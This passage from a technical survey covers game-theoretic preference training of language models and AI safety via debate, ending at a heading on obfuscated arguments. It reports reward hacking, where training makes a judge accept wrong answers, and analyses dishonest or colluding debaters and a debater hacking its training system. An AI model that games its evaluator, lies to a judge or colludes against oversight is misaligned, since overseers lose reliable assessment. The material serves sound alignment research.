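h(y, y') = η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)).

Regressing on this equation still requires estimates of the win rates. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and others introduced in 2023, needs only one verdict per pair. If y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, the loss for iterated training is

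(h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)².

This has the same minimum as regression on the true win rates, provided that both responses come from π_t:

1. Both losses contain the average of h², which doesn't depend on who won, because swapping the responses only changes the sign of h.
2. In the IPO loss, the only other term that depends on π is −η times the average of h(y_w, y_l). For a given pair, h(y_w, y_l) averages (2P(y ≻ y') − 1) · h(y, y') over possible verdicts.
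3. Averaging over pairs turns this into 4 times the average of g(y) · m_t(y), where m_t(y) is y's margin against π_t. Expanding the win-rate loss gives exactly the same term, since the margins average to zero under π_t.

So minimising the IPO loss exactly in each round is equivalent to running multiplicative weights, which is why iterative IPO also circles the equilibrium. Many developers draw several responses per prompt and keep only the best and the worst. The training pairs are no longer random draws from π_t, so the equivalence is only approximate.

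Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), from 2024, adapts this loss to the game with a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues, who use it inside COMAL, write the loss for a pair as

[log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − (1 − ητ) · log(π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)) − ητ · log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − η/2]².

The policy that minimizes the loss is the result of one step of online mirror descent with the penalty. The middle terms of the loss pull the policy towards a mixture of the previous policy and the reference policy. Liu and colleagues set ητ to 1/3, so the reference policy gets a third of the weight in the mixture.

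ONPO requires two such fits per round. One updates an auxiliary policy, and the other starts from that policy and produces the model that generates the next round's responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the same comparisons for both fits in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, so the method requires about twice as much fitting but no extra comparisons.

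Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and others introduced in 2024, replaces the squared loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. For each pair, the model's prediction is σ(h(y, y')/η) and the target is σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)). The prediction matches the target when h equals η times the difference in win rates, so the multiplicative-weights update again minimizes the loss.

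The practical version of DNO avoids estimating win rates by keeping only pairs with a clear winner and setting the target to 1. The original target could never exceed σ(1), or about 73%, because two win rates can differ by at most 1. With the target set to 1, the loss is −log σ(h(y_w, y_l)/η), which is the DPO loss with the previous round's model as the reference policy. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both regard practical DNO as iterative DPO.

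The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap between the winner's and loser's log-ratios. They can therefore fall even if the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. For example, let a = g(y_w)/η and b = g(y_l)/η. If a = −2 and b = −2.5, the IPO loss is zero. With a single pair and a definite verdict, SPPO's loss is proportional to

(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²,

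which is 10.25 in this example. SPPO therefore has a separate target for each response, and Wu and colleagues consider this especially useful when there is only one pair per prompt.

### Policy gradients and online IPO

The language-model version of Nash-MD, called Nash-MD-PG, updates the policy continuously instead of fitting a new one in each round. At every step, it draws a response y from the current policy and y' from an opponent, then moves the parameters in the direction

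∇log π(y | x) · [P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

The first factor is the direction that raises y's log-probability fastest. The bracket is positive if y's margin over y' exceeds the penalty for how much more likely y has become. Subtracting 1/2 reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy (the starting model), with weight β on the reference policy. The model plays against itself when β = 0 and learns the best response to the starting model when β = 1. The convergence theorem for Nash-MD uses a weight that shrinks during training, but the practical version keeps β fixed, which changes the final policy.

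Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that when training settles, the mixture is the equilibrium policy of a game with penalty τ/(1 − β), and the trained model is the best penalised reply to that mixture. With β = 0.125, this penalty is about 14% higher than τ.

They also show that IPO becomes self-play if its data comes from the current policy. Offline IPO uses a fixed set of comparisons and learns the best penalised reply to the policy that wrote the responses. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy and gets the verdict from a preference model. The loss is the one above with π_ref in place of π_t and 1/τ in place of η. The expansion of the square then gives

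average loss = average of h² − (4/τ) · average of g(y) · m(y) + a constant,

where g(y) is now log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and m(y) is y's margin against the current policy. We differentiate with respect to π while treating the sampled responses as fixed. The downhill direction is then a positive multiple of the average of ∇log π(y) · (m(y) − τg(y)), which is exactly the self-play update of Nash-MD-PG with β = 0. Both updates average to zero at the regularised equilibrium.

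The individual updates still differ, because online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses and Nash-MD-PG adjusts only one. Adjusting both can make the updates less noisy. Calandriello and colleagues combine the two-response update with Nash-MD's opponent in IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the mixture and settles at the same policy as Nash-MD-PG.

Online DPO doesn't lead to the regularised equilibrium of the preference game. With only two possible responses, that equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO (a policy where the average update is zero) only if people are evenly split between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point instead. Online DPO is therefore a useful control in experiments, because it can use the same fresh samples and preference model as methods that train towards the equilibrium.

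### Summarisation experiments

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on text summarisation using the TL;DR dataset. They trained all the models from the same starting model and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model from 2023, to compare the summaries. With β = 0.125, Nash-MD-PG beat the reward-based RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Against the same baseline, self-play won 48.9% of the time, and the model trained as a best response to the starting model won 14.8%.

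The β = 0.125 model beat the starting model in 98.2% of comparisons, whereas the model trained against the starting model beat it in only 94.3%. This is likely because a policy trained against a weak opponent soon has little left to gain, so the KL penalty stops it from improving further.

Munos and colleagues say that these results don't show that one method is superior. The baseline used a reward model and the other methods used a preference model, so a difference in quality between the two models could explain the results. They also used the same settings for all the game-based algorithms instead of tuning each one.

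Calandriello and colleagues did tune each algorithm. They trained 770-million-parameter policies to summarise news articles, using 3-billion-parameter preference and reward models trained on 92,820 comparisons. They ran each method with three random seeds, and PaLM 2 compared the summaries from each pair of runs on 2,000 prompts. The table shows how often the method in each row beat the method in each column.

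| | Online DPO | Nash-MD-PG | Reward-based RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | 50% | 52.0% | 72.7% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 48.0% | 50% | 72.9% |

The comparison between online IPO and online DPO is the most informative, because the two differ only in the loss and its tuned settings. The standard deviation across pairs of runs was 3.8 percentage points, so the 60.8% win rate is unlikely to be noise. But aiming at an equilibrium can't be the whole explanation, because Nash-MD-PG is also designed to reach one and did no better than online DPO. Updating both responses at once may matter more. The strength of the penalty may too, since online IPO and online DPO performed similarly when the penalty was weak.

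The results against reward-based RL are harder to interpret because Calandriello and colleagues chose that baseline first, then picked the other methods' checkpoints and settings by how well they did against it. Online DPO also won 72.7% of its comparisons with the baseline, so most of the advantage didn't require an equilibrium loss.

The two studies also rank self-play differently. Munos and colleagues found that Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125 beat self-play 59.2% of the time. In the later study, online IPO, whose average update is the same as self-play's, beat Nash-MD-PG. Munos and colleagues suggest that the difference in tuning could explain such discrepancies.

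### Instruction-following experiments

Experiments on general instructions mostly use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one written by GPT-4 Turbo. Because that model dates from 2023, the scores are useful for comparing training methods but not for judging how capable models are in 2026. The judge tends to favour long answers, so researchers usually report a length-controlled win rate.

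In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with SPPO for three rounds, using about 60,000 prompts in total. The model generated five responses to each prompt. They used PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, to compare the responses, and trained on the best and worst. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% over the three rounds. When they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 38.8%.

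They also ran iterative DPO and iterative IPO in the same set-up. DPO reached 24.2% in its second round and fell to 22.3% in the third. IPO fell from 23.8% after one round to 20.1% after three. Another group's public model, trained from the same Mistral model with three rounds of iterative DPO, scored higher, at 26.4%. SPPO therefore leads DPO by 2 to 4 points, depending on which DPO model we compare it with.

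Precise win rates did not matter much. When Wu and colleagues estimated each win rate from two responses instead of five, the final score fell from 28.5% to 28.3%. Zhang and colleagues object to SPPO because a reliable estimate within 10 percentage points takes more than 100 comparisons per response. Their statistics are correct, but the method worked without that accuracy.

Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, for much longer. They divided the prompts into six parts, used one part per iteration, and trained for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through the prompts. An 8-billion-parameter preference model chose the training pairs and also judged the results on AlpacaEval's prompts. COMAL's best checkpoint beat the best checkpoints of the other methods by these margins:

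| Opponent | COMAL's win rate |
|---|---|
| INPO, weak penalty | 51.3% |
| INPO, strong penalty | 55.2% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% |
| IPO, one pass | 68.8% |
| DPO, one pass | 70.6% |
| Starting model | 74.5% |

COMAL and weak-penalty INPO shared the first two passes. COMAL then made the current model its new reference policy, but Liu and colleagues also cut η by a factor of five to keep training stable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reference. The 51.3% win rate also isn't clear evidence of an improvement, because with 805 prompts the standard error is about 1.8 points. Better evidence for COMAL is that it kept improving until the sixth pass, while both versions of INPO began to decline after the fifth. Iterative IPO improved fastest at first but soon fell behind, and its answers grew rapidly longer.

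In a newer comparison, published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained ONPO from two starting models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, using eight responses per prompt and an 8-billion-parameter preference model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries.

| Method | AlpacaEval, Mistral | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Llama |
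|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 28.3% | 22.2% | 31.9% |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 38.5% | 24.5% | 32.9% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 44.2% | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 48.6% | 29.7% | 36.4% |

ONPO leads in three of the four columns, but the gaps between methods vary widely by benchmark. With Llama, SPPO is 10 points ahead of iterative DPO on AlpacaEval but only 1 point ahead on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, the Llama model trained with iterative DPO scored 8.34, slightly above SPPO and INPO and slightly below ONPO's 8.40. Zhang and colleagues give one score per method and don't report the spread across training runs.

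Training on preferences can also make a model worse at other tasks. Wu and colleagues found that three rounds of iterative DPO lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 41.9% to 32.3%, while its score after SPPO was 42.7%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Mistral's average score on six academic benchmarks changed little, from 54.6% before training to between 54.3% and 55.4% after training with each of the four methods.

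These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Calandriello and colleagues at Google DeepMind left it to future work to train a full conversational agent with a larger model. None of these papers reports that a laboratory used its method to train a commercial assistant.

### How much the game contributes

Fresh samples seem to account for much of the improvement. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, iterative IPO beat one-pass IPO 58.8% of the time, though the two methods use the same type of loss. Iterative IPO drew new responses from the model as it improved, while one-pass IPO used responses from the starting model. Iterative IPO also trained for longer, so fresh samples may not explain the whole difference.

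Wu and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much SPPO's loss adds. SPPO raised Mistral's AlpacaEval score by 11.4 points. Their own iterative DPO, which used the same prompts, sampling method and preference model, raised it by at most 7.1 points, or about 60% as much. The publicly released DPO model achieved about 80% of SPPO's improvement.

A preference model may also give better feedback than a reward model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which a preference model was consistently more accurate on a standard benchmark than a reward model trained from the same base model and data. But iterative DPO can also use a preference model's outputs, so this advantage doesn't depend on playing the preference game.

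The remaining effect, that of the loss, is positive in most of the comparisons here, but it is less clear whether the loss helps by bringing the policy closer to equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ONPO's results reflect its better bound on the duality gap. After T rounds, the bound for the average policy is 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence that any policy can have from the starting model. They describe three rounds as typical in practice. Since a duality gap can't exceed 1, the bound is informative after three rounds only if D is below 9/16. Even a policy that always gives a response to which the starting model assigns a probability of one half has a divergence of 0.69, and D is far larger for a language model. They also prove that ONPO's last policy converges linearly if the equilibrium is unique, but that result gives no useful bound after three rounds.

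The experiments don't measure the distance from equilibrium either. A win rate above 50% against six models shows only that none of those six exploits the policy. To estimate the duality gap, researchers would have to train a new opponent to beat the finished policy, and even that would give only a lower bound. They would also need to check whether the preference model's verdicts contain cycles on the training prompts. Without cycles, the unpenalised equilibrium is a Condorcet winner, and the ability to mix responses doesn't contribute to the improvement.

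### Exploiting the judge

Self-play can make the judge prefer a model's answers without making them better. Wu and colleagues saw this when they compared their models using PairRM, the preference model that had guided the training. In the third round, iterative IPO beat SPPO according to PairRM, even though IPO was 8 points behind on AlpacaEval. IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO, and Wu and colleagues attribute the result to IPO exploiting PairRM's preference for long answers.

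Mathematics problems make exploitation easier to measure because researchers can check the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The model then judged each answer without seeing the correct one, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted on the 1,319 test problems rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

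The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after. Other judges also accepted more wrong answers after training, with the rate rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, 55% of the new wrong answers passed. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the cause was the judge, not the training algorithm.

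The more often the model is wrong, the more room it has to exploit the judge. If its accuracy is A, the pass rate can exceed A by at most 1 − A, which happens when the judge accepts everything. In the main experiment, the gap was 73.5 points, close to the limit of about 79. When the model could reason step by step and was right 84% of the time before training, the gap was only 8.6 points.

In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted or rejected answers one at a time, and the model had no opponent. This wasn't a preference game, so the result isn't evidence about cycles or convergence. It does show that a policy can do very well by a judge's standards without becoming more accurate. The 50% guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it also uses the judge's standards. If the answer the judge most prefers is a convincing error, a better algorithm will find that error more reliably.

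Pairwise comparison might help if an error is easier to spot beside a correct answer. But a model with 20% accuracy seldom produces such a pair. If it draws two independent answers to each problem, both are wrong in at least 64% of pairs, and the judge can then reward only the more convincing wrong answer. No experiment described here tests whether pairwise self-play would have prevented the rise in Zhou's pass rate.

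Zhou found a way to make this judge much harder to fool. When told to recompute the solution while looking at the candidate answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%. When Zhou used these stricter verdicts as the training reward, the rate stayed at zero. However, this method works only if the judge can solve the problem and compare final answers exactly, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays or advice, where many different responses can be good.

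### Solving the game without training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (September 2026) avoids training. For each prompt, it samples responses from the reference policy and solves the small game among them. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons per prompt with 16 responses and 2,016 with 64.

Choosing among several responses can help a lot even without solving a game. Wu and colleagues drew 16 responses from the Mistral model before SPPO training and kept the one that PairRM scored highest. This raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 22.5%, almost half the gain from three rounds of SPPO. The same selection raised the trained model's win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%, so selection can add to the gains from training.

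The equilibrium of the small game guarantees a 50% win rate only against the responses in the sample, so its usefulness depends on coverage, meaning how likely the reference policy is to produce the responses that matter. Suppose the reference policy in the A, B, C game gives A only 1% of the time. A sample of 16 responses then misses A about 85% of the time. If the sample contains B but not A, the small game's equilibrium always gives B, which wins only 40% of the time against A. Reducing the chance of missing A to 5% would take a sample of about 300 responses.

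More samples also give the judge more opportunities to make a harmful mistake. Suppose one response in a thousand is a convincing error that the judge prefers to everything else. It appears in about 1.6% of samples of 16 but in 63% of samples of 1,000, and whenever it appears, the equilibrium assigns it all the probability. Zhou found the same kind of exploitation in code and competition maths by selecting the best of several answers, without any training. The best sample size therefore depends on whether good responses that the reference policy rarely writes are more common than bad ones that the judge overrates.

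## Debate as a zero-sum game before a judge

In debate, each model can attack the other's answer before the judge decides. This might reveal a convincing error that nobody would point out to the judge in the preference game.

### The rules

In the game Irving and colleagues define, each debater first states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. The debaters then take turns making short statements, and each one's payoff is its probability of winning the judge's verdict. Developers need the debate only for training. Afterwards, a user can ask the model a question and take its opening answer.

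Without the statements, and if neither debater sees the other's answer before choosing its own, debate is the preference game, because the judge just compares two answers. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show that adding the statements keeps this structure. Once the debaters have chosen answers y and y', the rest of the debate is its own zero-sum game, whose value gives the probability V(y, y') that the debater defending y wins if both argue as well as possible. If a coin toss decides who speaks first and the judge treats the debaters alike, V is antisymmetric, so we can put V in the payoff table in place of P. This changes which answers beat which, but the 50% guarantee still holds.

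Strategies are much more complicated in debate, however, because a pure strategy consists of an answer plus a reply to every exchange that could have taken place so far, rather than a single response. With four statements and two options for each, there are only 16 possible exchanges, but the debater who speaks first has 32 pure strategies for the argument and the other has 1,024. A debater may also avoid a lie because the opponent would refute it, so a well-played debate might contain no refutations.

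Lying is harder when the debaters must state their answers first, because a liar can't change its answer later. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

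### When defending the truth pays

The case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters in every Nash equilibrium tell the truth as convincingly as they can while looking for details the other has missed. They also hope that self-play can find approximate equilibria, and that the resulting models are about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

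A small example shows how much harder lying has to be. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and an unaided judge picks the false one with probability 0.6. If the debaters disagree, the honest one convincingly exposes the false answer's flaw with probability q, and the judge then picks the truth. Otherwise the judge chooses as before. The truth wins with probability 0.4 + 0.6q. The table gives the payoff to the debater choosing the row.

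| | Opponent defends the truth | Opponent defends the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the truth | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.6q |
| Defend the falsehood | 0.6 − 0.6q | 0.5 |

If q is above 1/6, defending the truth is better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. If q is below 1/6, defending the falsehood is dominant.

At equilibrium, even a small advantage determines which answer both debaters give. With q = 0.2, the true answer wins only 52% of disagreements, yet both debaters always give it. With q = 0.1, debate raises the judge's accuracy from 40% to 46%, but both debaters still lie. For the debaters to be truthful, the judge has to be right more than half the time when they disagree, not just more accurate than without debate.

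The example also leaves out false objections. Suppose that when the judge would otherwise pick the truth, the liar persuades the judge to reject it with probability s. The truth then wins with probability 0.4(1 − s) + 0.6q, so q must exceed 1/6 + 2s/3 for the truth to win more than half the time. If s is 0.25, this threshold doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that some positions may be harder to defend whether or not they are true, perhaps because the argument for them has more parts. If the truth is harder to defend, a debater that can choose its answer will choose the falsehood. Hubinger suggests that cross-examination, where a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent, might reduce this problem.

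Training can also change q. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, get no more practice at exposing lies, and forget how to do it. In the example, q would fall below 1/6, and a debater that went back to lying would win until its opponent relearned the skill. Training against a pool of earlier versions of the debaters sometimes prevents such cycles, but isn't guaranteed to.

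Neither debater has to lie in this game, because both may defend the same answer. Hubinger describes a version in which the second debater must defend the second most likely answer, so it has to argue for an answer it doesn't believe.

### What a simple judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The range of questions this judge can settle grows with the number of statements:

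- With no statements, the judge can settle only the problems it can solve alone, which form the class P.
- With one statement from one model, the judge can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a sudoku. These form the class NP.
- With two statements, Alice's claim is true if she can say something that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies.
- With polynomially many statements, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time.

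The proof uses a standard theorem that any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE can be written in the form

the answer to q is yes if and only if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses x₁, x₃ and so on. Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob says if the answer is yes, and Bob has one to anything Alice says if it is no.

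For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the count below 8 is right, so he challenges the other. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the claim about 12 to 15. She then claims that one of 12 and 13 is prime and that one of 14 and 15 is. Bob challenges the claim about 14 and 15, and Alice has to say which is prime. If she picks 15, the judge only has to notice that it is 3 × 5.

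Bob has nothing to challenge if Alice tells the truth throughout, but if her total is wrong, at least one of her two counts must be wrong too, so he can always challenge that one. A debate over the numbers below 2^100, about 10^30 of them, takes only 100 rounds.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the judge and the debaters. The judge must apply H without error to any possible exchange, and someone must have chosen an H that suits the problem. The debaters must play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know which count is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which studies how few bits of a debate a judge needs to read, also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Three of its authors have designed other protocols for debaters with limited computation.

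The same halving method can check a long simulation only if every step is deterministic. If the steps are random, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob then has no single false step to challenge. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn the resulting game.

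### Debates that only reveal facts

Kovařík and Carey ask when optimal debaters give true answers. In their framework, both debaters see the state of the world and the judge sees only what they reveal, plus the result of one experiment. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to the correct answer in every possible world.

They apply this framework to feature debates, where the world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image. The question asks for a number f between 0 and 1 that depends on the features. Each debater makes N statements, each revealing one feature. Debaters can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge starts with correct prior probabilities, updates them on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate f̂. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first debater's payoff is

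|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second debater's is minus this amount. Each therefore wants its own answer to be closer to the judge's estimate.

When the answers differ, one debater pushes the estimate up and the other pushes it down. With best play, the final estimate is highest when the debater pushing up speaks last and lowest when the other debater does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between these two estimates, inclusive. If the question depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them, so both estimates equal the truth and only the true answer is optimal. If it depends on N + 1 features, the answer can be completely wrong.

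They describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- One side may need more statements than the other. Suppose that ten features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that all ten are in fact 1, and that the question is whether they are. With five statements each, one debater reveals five of the 1s while the other reveals irrelevant features. The judge's estimate ends at 1/32, so both debaters do best to answer about 3%, although the correct answer is 100%.
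- The judge may keep changing sides. If the question is whether the number of 1s is odd, each new 1 reverses the answer. A judge who expects 1s to be rare will be confident after each statement that no more are coming, so whoever speaks last wins.
- A dishonest debater may stall. It can reveal an unlikely problem, and the honest debater then has to spend a statement revealing an equally unlikely fact that resolves it. With enough such problems, the honest debater runs out of statements.

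These failures depend heavily on the rule that each statement can reveal only one feature. If debaters could make general claims, one could claim that all ten features are 1 and challenge the other to name an exception. Since no exception exists, a single exchange would settle the question. With 1,024 features, the halving method would settle whether the number of 1s is odd in ten rounds. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to the success of debate but leave modelling them to future work.

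Feature debate works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each piece then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "yes", so both debaters reveal their strongest evidence and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The judge's error comes from the evidence nobody had time to reveal. For example, suppose the judge starts at 50%, the evidence for "yes" has strengths 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the evidence for "no" has strengths 3 and 1. All the evidence together gives log-odds of 2, or an 88% probability of "yes". With one statement each, the judge ends at 27%. It takes three statements each to reach 50% and five to reach 88%. A short debate therefore favours the side with a few strong arguments over the side with many weak ones.

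Debate can also give approximate answers quickly when each successive feature matters less. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature. If the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in f, the second for at most a quarter, and so on, their proof implies that 55 rounds bring the error below 0.6% of that variation.

One suggested way to detect failures is to swap the order of speaking. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. But this test can miss serious errors. In the example with ten features, the estimate ends at 1/32 whoever speaks first.

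### Debates between superintelligences

In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) analyses agents that know the correct answer and reason perfectly about one another. The agents answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human must accept their answer. Otherwise, they present evidence for many rounds, and the human picks the answer with the most support.

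The result depends on two parameters, λ and ε. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to a false answer's score but 1 + λ to the true answer's score, so λ is positive if the truth is easier to support. An agent's payoff is 1 if the human selects it, plus ε if the human ends up with the correct answer, so a negative ε means that the agents prefer the human to be wrong. If several agents gave the winning answer, the human selects one at random.

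Sornwanee proves the following results for two possible answers when λ and ε are both small.

| | Even number of agents | Odd number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| λ > 0, ε < 0 | All tell the truth | All lie |
| λ < 0, ε > 0 | All lie | All tell the truth |

With two agents and a positive λ, the true answer wins any disagreement. The second agent therefore tells the truth whatever the first one said, because telling the truth wins if the first agent lied, and lying loses if the first agent told the truth. Knowing this, the first agent tells the truth too. If λ is negative, the same reasoning makes both agents lie, even if they would like the human to be right. The outcome thus depends only on whether the truth is easier to support, which is close to Irving and colleagues' central claim.

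With an odd number of agents, there can't be a tie, so the answer with more backers wins and λ doesn't matter. The agents' slight preference about whether the human is right then decides which answer they all give. This result depends on the human treating every agent's evidence as independent, and so counting the same point three times if three agents make it.

### Why the payoffs are zero-sum

Two debaters with zero-sum payoffs gain nothing by agreeing to mislead the judge. Their chances of winning always add up to 1, so no agreement can improve both. Suppose each knows of a flaw in the other's answer and they agree to keep quiet. Each wins half the time, but either could do better by breaking the agreement and pointing out the other's flaw.

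Irving and colleagues argue that rewarding both debaters for being honest would make debate less safe. Nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the debaters could earn it by telling lies that sound consistent. Suppose each debater gets an extra 0.6 if the judge finds no flaw in either answer. If both keep quiet about each other's flaws, each gets 1.1. A debater who exposes the other gets at most 1, so silence is an equilibrium.

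Debaters with zero-sum payoffs can still share some interests. They may care about something besides winning, as in Sornwanee's model when ε isn't zero. Irving and colleagues also consider a debater that hacks the training system so that both sides win every time. If q is below 1/6 in the earlier example, both debaters lie without any agreement, because telling the truth would lower either one's chance of winning.

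Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, object that competition can make debate uninformative. They model debate as cheap talk, a game in which messages don't directly affect the players' payoffs. This game always has an equilibrium in which the messages are unrelated to the truth, so competition alone can't guarantee that the judge does better than without a debate. They describe this as a worst case that is compatible with trials in which debate helped.

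The argument assumes that debaters can send the same messages whatever the truth is. They can't do so successfully in the prime-counting game, because the judge checks the last claim and catches the liar. Chen, Niu and colleagues propose rewarding both debaters for how much their messages reveal about the correct answer. To use this as a training payoff, developers would need to already know the correct answer or have another way to estimate how informative the messages were. In their experiments, Chen, Niu and colleagues prompted models to collaborate instead of training them on this payoff.

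### Blind spots and questions without a right answer

Debate can't correct a mistaken belief that the judge won't give up. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a true answer may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges. This helps if the judges make independent mistakes and each is right more than half the time, but it makes the result worse if they tend to make the same mistake. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 72% of the time about one story and 29% about another. If three judges with these accuracies voted independently, the majority would be right 81% of the time about the first story but only 20% about the second.

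*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. A diverse jury helps only if enough of its members don't share the error.

The debaters can have blind spots too. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both so that they are evenly matched, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. A copy should be good at catching deliberate lies because it has the same information as the liar, but it is also likely to make the same honest mistakes. Suppose that in the earlier example a debater that detects the flaw convinces the judge half the time, but both copies miss the flaw with probability c. Then q = (1 − c)/2, which is above 1/6 only if c is below 2/3.

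Using two different models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This was more common among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

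The judge has to pick a winner even when both answers are wrong. If neither debater knows the correct answer, the one with the more persuasive wrong answer wins. Irving and colleagues would therefore have the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To win, Bob would need to name an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. The judge has to set the standard carefully, because debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins.

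It can also be unclear whether such an answer is a failure. In a feature debate about whether the number of 1s is odd, the optimal answer is 1/2 if 0s and 1s are equally likely and the debaters can make too few statements to settle the question. Kovařík and Carey count this answer as an error of 1/2, but it accurately describes what the judge can conclude from the evidence.

Some questions have no correct answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models debated subjective questions before judges with assigned personas, such as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. Debaters trained to win on such questions would learn to appeal to the judge's tastes, because there is no lie to refute.

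## Debate protocols that make honesty an optimal strategy

In the 2018 debate game, the true answer wins if both debaters play optimally, but optimal play can require unlimited computation. In the prime-counting example, Bob might know that Alice's total is wrong but be unable to work out which half to challenge. Researchers have since designed protocols (sets of rules and payoffs) meant to let an honest debater win with realistic resources.

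### Obfuscated arguments

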